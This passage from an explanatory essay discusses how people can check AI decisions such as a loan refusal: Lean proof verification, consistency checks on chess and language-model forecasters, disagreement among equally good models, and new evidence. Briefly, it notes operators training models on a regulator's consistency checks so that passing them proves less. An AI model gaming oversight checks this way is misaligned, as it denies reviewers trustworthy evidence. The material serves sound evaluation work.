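Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked down to the basic rules of logic, usually by computer. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed four things: the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

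People still have to check that the code proves the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns equations of the form $a^n + b^n = c^n$ in positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so a careless translation of the theorem is false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. A model that predicts health costs instead of health needs has a similar defect, since it may perfectly predict the wrong quantity.

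The checking program can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Developers responded by writing more independent checkers, including some that come with a proof of their own correctness.

A bank has nothing comparable to offer Aisha. Nothing in her file logically implies that she will default, and an estimate of 0.73 is consistent with her repaying or defaulting. The cryptographic proofs described earlier could certify which rule the bank applied to her, but not that the resulting judgment was correct.

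Checking a decision that depends on fixed legal conditions is somewhat like checking a mathematical proof. A system that grants or refuses a benefit could list each condition and the document that shows whether it is met, and a reviewer could check the list without knowing how the system compiled it. When the law or a bank requires a forecast, reviewers need other tests.

### Contradictions between answers

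Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for answers that cannot all be right. A consistency check has a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the answers, chosen so that the correct answers must satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfy $P$. If a model $f$ is consistent, then

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

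For example, let $x_2$ be a copy of Aisha's file with more debt and no other change. If the bank would approve $x_2$, it should also approve Aisha's file. If it approves $x_2$ but refuses Aisha, at least one of the decisions is wrong, and a reviewer can tell this without knowing the right decision in either case.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Rotating a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling cannot change who is winning. Yet rotating 200,000 such positions changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent (about 180 positions), on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to 0. A system with an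 excellent overall record can therefore still make serious errors in single decisions.

They also asked two OpenAI language models about future events. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
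| Forecasts that can only move one way, such as a world record, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of two events, separately and given each other, obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The experiment closest to Aisha's case used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each should get bail, then decided again on versions of the record with more or fewer crimes, or a more or less serious charge. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, it refused bail on the real record and granted it on a worse one.

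A suspect in one of those cases has good evidence that something is wrong, but not that he should get bail, because the model may have been right to refuse him and wrong to approve the worse version of his record. Suppose the model errs in 5 percent of cases, its errors on the two versions are independent, and it was equally likely beforehand that both versions deserved bail or that neither did. Given the contradiction, the chance that the refusal was wrong is about half. That is ten times the usual error rate, which easily justifies reviewing the refusal but doesn't justify releasing him automatically.

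Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about loans. Using German credit data, they trained a model complex enough to mistake chance patterns for real ones. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382, which conflicts with the rule that a smaller loan should be no harder to get. They prove that even when the rule is correct, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant. Such rules can also be wrong. For example, a very high income may come from volatile self-employment, so it may be reasonable to treat it as riskier than a somewhat lower one.

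A contradiction is more useful when the two files differ only in something the decision-maker isn't allowed to consider. If changing an applicant's race turns a refusal into an approval, the reviewer doesn't need to know which answer was correct, because the bank probably broke the law either way. The same method could expose the insurer's model from the last section, which refused treatment more often to patients who were unlikely to appeal. A reviewer could keep the medical facts fixed and vary only the signs that a patient would appeal. In such cases it seems fair to cancel the refusal and require a new decision by a method that ignores the forbidden fact.

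### Who should look for contradictions, and what consistency proves

These checks only require the decision-maker to let someone submit altered files, as with the what-if queries discussed earlier. But if the model is good, a few queries per person will seldom find a contradiction. At Leela's rate of 0.6 percent, five checks would have about a 3 percent chance of finding one, while a regulator running 10,000 would expect to find 60. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures by searching for them deliberately as by testing random positions. The regulator could then notify the people affected by the conflicting decisions.

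*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules and measured contradictions by the profit someone could make from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60 percent chance of winning an election. If it traded at those prices, someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, failed more than half of the checks on whether the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to 1.

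Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was as high as 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But for the rule about opposites, it ranged from 0.67 to −0.36, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of models and note that stronger models may be better at both consistency and forecasting.

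Newer models still contradict themselves, though the contradictions can be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. Its answers contradicted each other enough to let a bettor guarantee a profit of at least 0.1 percent of the stake in 48 of the 100 combinations, but a profit of at least 1 percent in only 6.

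Finding no contradictions in a model's answers is much weaker evidence than finding one. A bank that refuses every applicant, for example, never contradicts itself. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) adds that consistency checks fail when a model has a consistent false belief. If the bank's model wrongly treats all contract nurses as bad risks, it can refuse every one of them without contradicting itself.

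Operators can also train a model to be more coherent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies that did this. Training for accuracy can help too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on the outcomes of past events reduced exploitable contradictions by 15 percent overall, although the model got worse on some checks. If operators train on the regulator's checks, passing them will prove less, so the regulator should keep some of them secret.

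For the second look, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) suggests combining the evidence behind both forecasts and reasoning about it together, rather than just choosing one of the two answers. The bank could ask why its model approved the applicant with more debt and whether the same considerations apply to Aisha. This may produce a better estimate, but a reviewer still can't confirm it directly.

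### Equally good models that disagree

When a bank trains a model, some of its choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate but disagree about one person. This is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "Rashomon set" for a random sample of the models that the same process could have produced.

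Their Theorem 4 turns this disagreement into a minimum error rate. Let $P_H$ be the probability over random draws of those choices. As before, $d(x)$ is the decision that the person's true facts warrant and $\hat{d}(x)$ is the model's decision. If the recorded facts are correct, then

$$P_H\big(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)\big) \geq \min\big\{P_H(\hat{d}(x) = 1),\; P_H(\hat{d}(x) = 0)\big\}$$

Suppose the bank refused Aisha, but 30 of 100 equally good models would have approved her. If she should get the loan, the 70 models that refuse her are wrong, and if she shouldn't, the other 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

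The theorem shows that the bank's method is unreliable for her. It does not show which answer is correct, or that her refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If her true facts warrant a refusal, the bank got it right, even though it could easily have drawn a model that got it wrong. The theorem would also give 30 percent if 70 of the 100 models approved her, although her case for a loan would then be much stronger.

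The disagreement can also have different causes. If the 100 estimates all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the estimates are close, and the models disagree only because Aisha is near the threshold. If the estimates run from 0.50 to 0.95, the models have little information about people like her, and the bank should probably gather more before deciding.

If 30 of the 100 models approve her loan, a second look seems right. If 70 approve it, reversing the refusal is reasonable unless the bank can show that its chosen model is better than the others, because otherwise she was refused because of an arbitrary choice of model. The bank could avoid most of these disputes by basing its decisions on the average of the models' estimates. But even if all 100 models refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

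This test requires more work from the bank than a consistency check, because the bank must train the extra models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw these models at random and without regard to the applicant, so that it cannot select ones that agree with its decision. They also want the bank to tell each applicant how much the models disagreed about their case.

### When only a few very large models exist

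Nobody can afford to train 100 copies of a leading AI model to settle a complaint about a mortgage. The developer still made arbitrary choices in training the model, but made them only once, so nobody can see what the alternatives would have produced.

One substitute is to vary things that are easier to change, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the documents, or a short final round of training on the bank's own loans. This would reveal some of the disagreement, but it probably underestimates the total because the original training stays the same. Even if all the variants refuse Aisha, versions of the model with different original training might still have approved her.

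Another is to ask models from different companies. With only four, the test often misses real disagreement. If each model independently had a 30 percent chance of approving her, all four would give the same answer about a quarter of the time:

$$0.7^4 + 0.3^4 \approx 0.25$$

Shi and colleagues found that in practice their errors are not independent, so agreement would be even more common. The models also come from different processes and may differ in quality, so Theorem 4 no longer applies directly. If the bank's model is clearly the best available, the bank can reasonably answer that a weaker model's approval proves little. A large disagreement would still be a good reason to re-examine the decision, especially if the other models performed equally well on past loans.

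### Facts the system never considered

Aisha may also know something relevant that the bank never asked about. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Such facts are overruling evidence if considering them changes the decision. In their notation, $X$ is the information the system used and $E$ is the extra evidence. $E$ overrules the decision when $d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x, e)$.

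Their Theorem 6 is meant to justify listening. It assumes that the decision-maker has the best possible model both with and without the extra evidence, so that each gives the true probability for the information it uses. The expected share of decisions that are wrong about the world is then supposed to be no higher with the evidence than without it:

$$P(d_{X,E} \neq d^*) \leq P(d_X \neq d^*)$$

This holds when the threshold is 0.5, but it can fail at other thresholds, including the bank's 0.80. Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85 percent chance of repaying, so the bank approves them all. A new fact then divides them into 100 people with a 95 percent chance and 100 with a 75 percent chance, and the bank refuses the second group.

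| | Without the new fact | With the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, but would default | 30 | 5 |
| Refused, but would repay | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 (15%) | 80 (40%) |
| Cost, if a default is four times as bad as a wrong refusal | 120 | 95 |

The number of errors rises, but their cost to the bank falls. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if the bank considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, because the odds at 0.80 are 4 to 1. By that measure, more information never makes the best possible decisions worse on average. This is still a good argument for considering new evidence, but it rests on the bank's interests, and 75 people in the example lose a loan they would have repaid.

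The assumption that models are optimal is the larger problem in practice. The bank's model has no input for most facts people might raise, so nobody has calculated $d_{X,E}$. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that the roles then reverse, so the applicant has to explain why the fact changes her chances enough, and the two sides end up negotiating.

Bayes' rule can at least make the negotiation more precise. Aisha's estimated repayment probability of 0.73 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1, and she needs 4 to 1. Among people with files like hers, the new fact therefore has to be about 1.5 times as common in those who repay as in those who default. A signed contract for a permanent job might meet that standard. An applicant with an estimate of 0.40 would need a fact six times as common in those who repay.

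If the bank's model can read ordinary documents, the bank could let it weigh the fact. This avoids replacing the model's judgment with a weaker one, but the reviewer then can't tell whether the model gave the contract too little weight. A loan officer who knows something important that the model didn't could decide instead. The officer should remember that applicants will submit good news and keep quiet about bad news, so a missing fact may also be informative.

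This test requires a way for the decision-maker to receive evidence and a person or system able to weigh it. Verified, decisive evidence justifies reversal, as when version histories show that the student wrote the essay herself. Other evidence justifies a new decision that takes it into account. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this test most important when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. Sometimes no evidence exists at the time to overrule a wrong refusal, as when a loan applicant would repay only because she later wins the lottery.

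### Track records and outcomes nobody sees

A bank may answer all of these challenges by pointing out that its model has usually been right. That record is useful to Aisha, but it only describes how the model performs across a group. The model might be right about 95 percent of all applicants but only 60 percent of nurses on one-year contracts, and the second figure is more relevant to a nurse on such a contract.

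Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer people. If 15 of 20 similar borrowers repaid, the observed rate is 75 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51 to 91 percent. Rates in that range could justify either a clear refusal or a clear approval. With 2,000 borrowers and the same observed rate, the range would be roughly 73 to 77 percent, but a group that large would probably include many people quite unlike her.

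Refused loans are a more fundamental difficulty, because the lender can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 people, of whom 900 repay, and refuses another 500. If none of those 500 would have repaid, the bank was right about 1,400 of the 1,500 applicants, or 93 percent. If all of them would have, it was right about only 900, or 60 percent. The bank's records are the same in both cases. If its model wrongly refuses every contract nurse, the bank will have no repayment records for them that could reveal the mistake.

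Predicting the missing outcomes with another model doesn't solve this. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to estimate what would have happened to existing loans at different interest rates. These outcomes couldn't be observed, so the researchers checked whether the predictions followed two logical rules. A repaid loan should still be repaid at a lower rate, and 99.6 percent of the predictions followed this rule. A written-off loan should still fail at a higher rate, which 85.3 percent predicted correctly under the rule. The checks found some clear errors, but a prediction can follow the rules and still be wrong.

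The bank could test the model most directly by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If the model is right, about 219 of 300 people with estimates around 0.73 should repay. If 255 repaid, or 85 percent, the model would be too pessimistic about them, and as a group they would clear the bank's threshold of 0.80. The bank should then correct the model and reconsider everyone it had refused on those estimates. Aisha could get her refusal reversed this way without proving anything about herself.

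But even if the model were well calibrated, 81 of the 300 would default, so few banks would run such a trial without a strong reason or a legal duty. Releasing randomly chosen defendants whom a court considers dangerous would be much harder to justify. Angelova and colleagues did their bail study without such a trial, but their method could not show whether any particular detainee would have returned to court.
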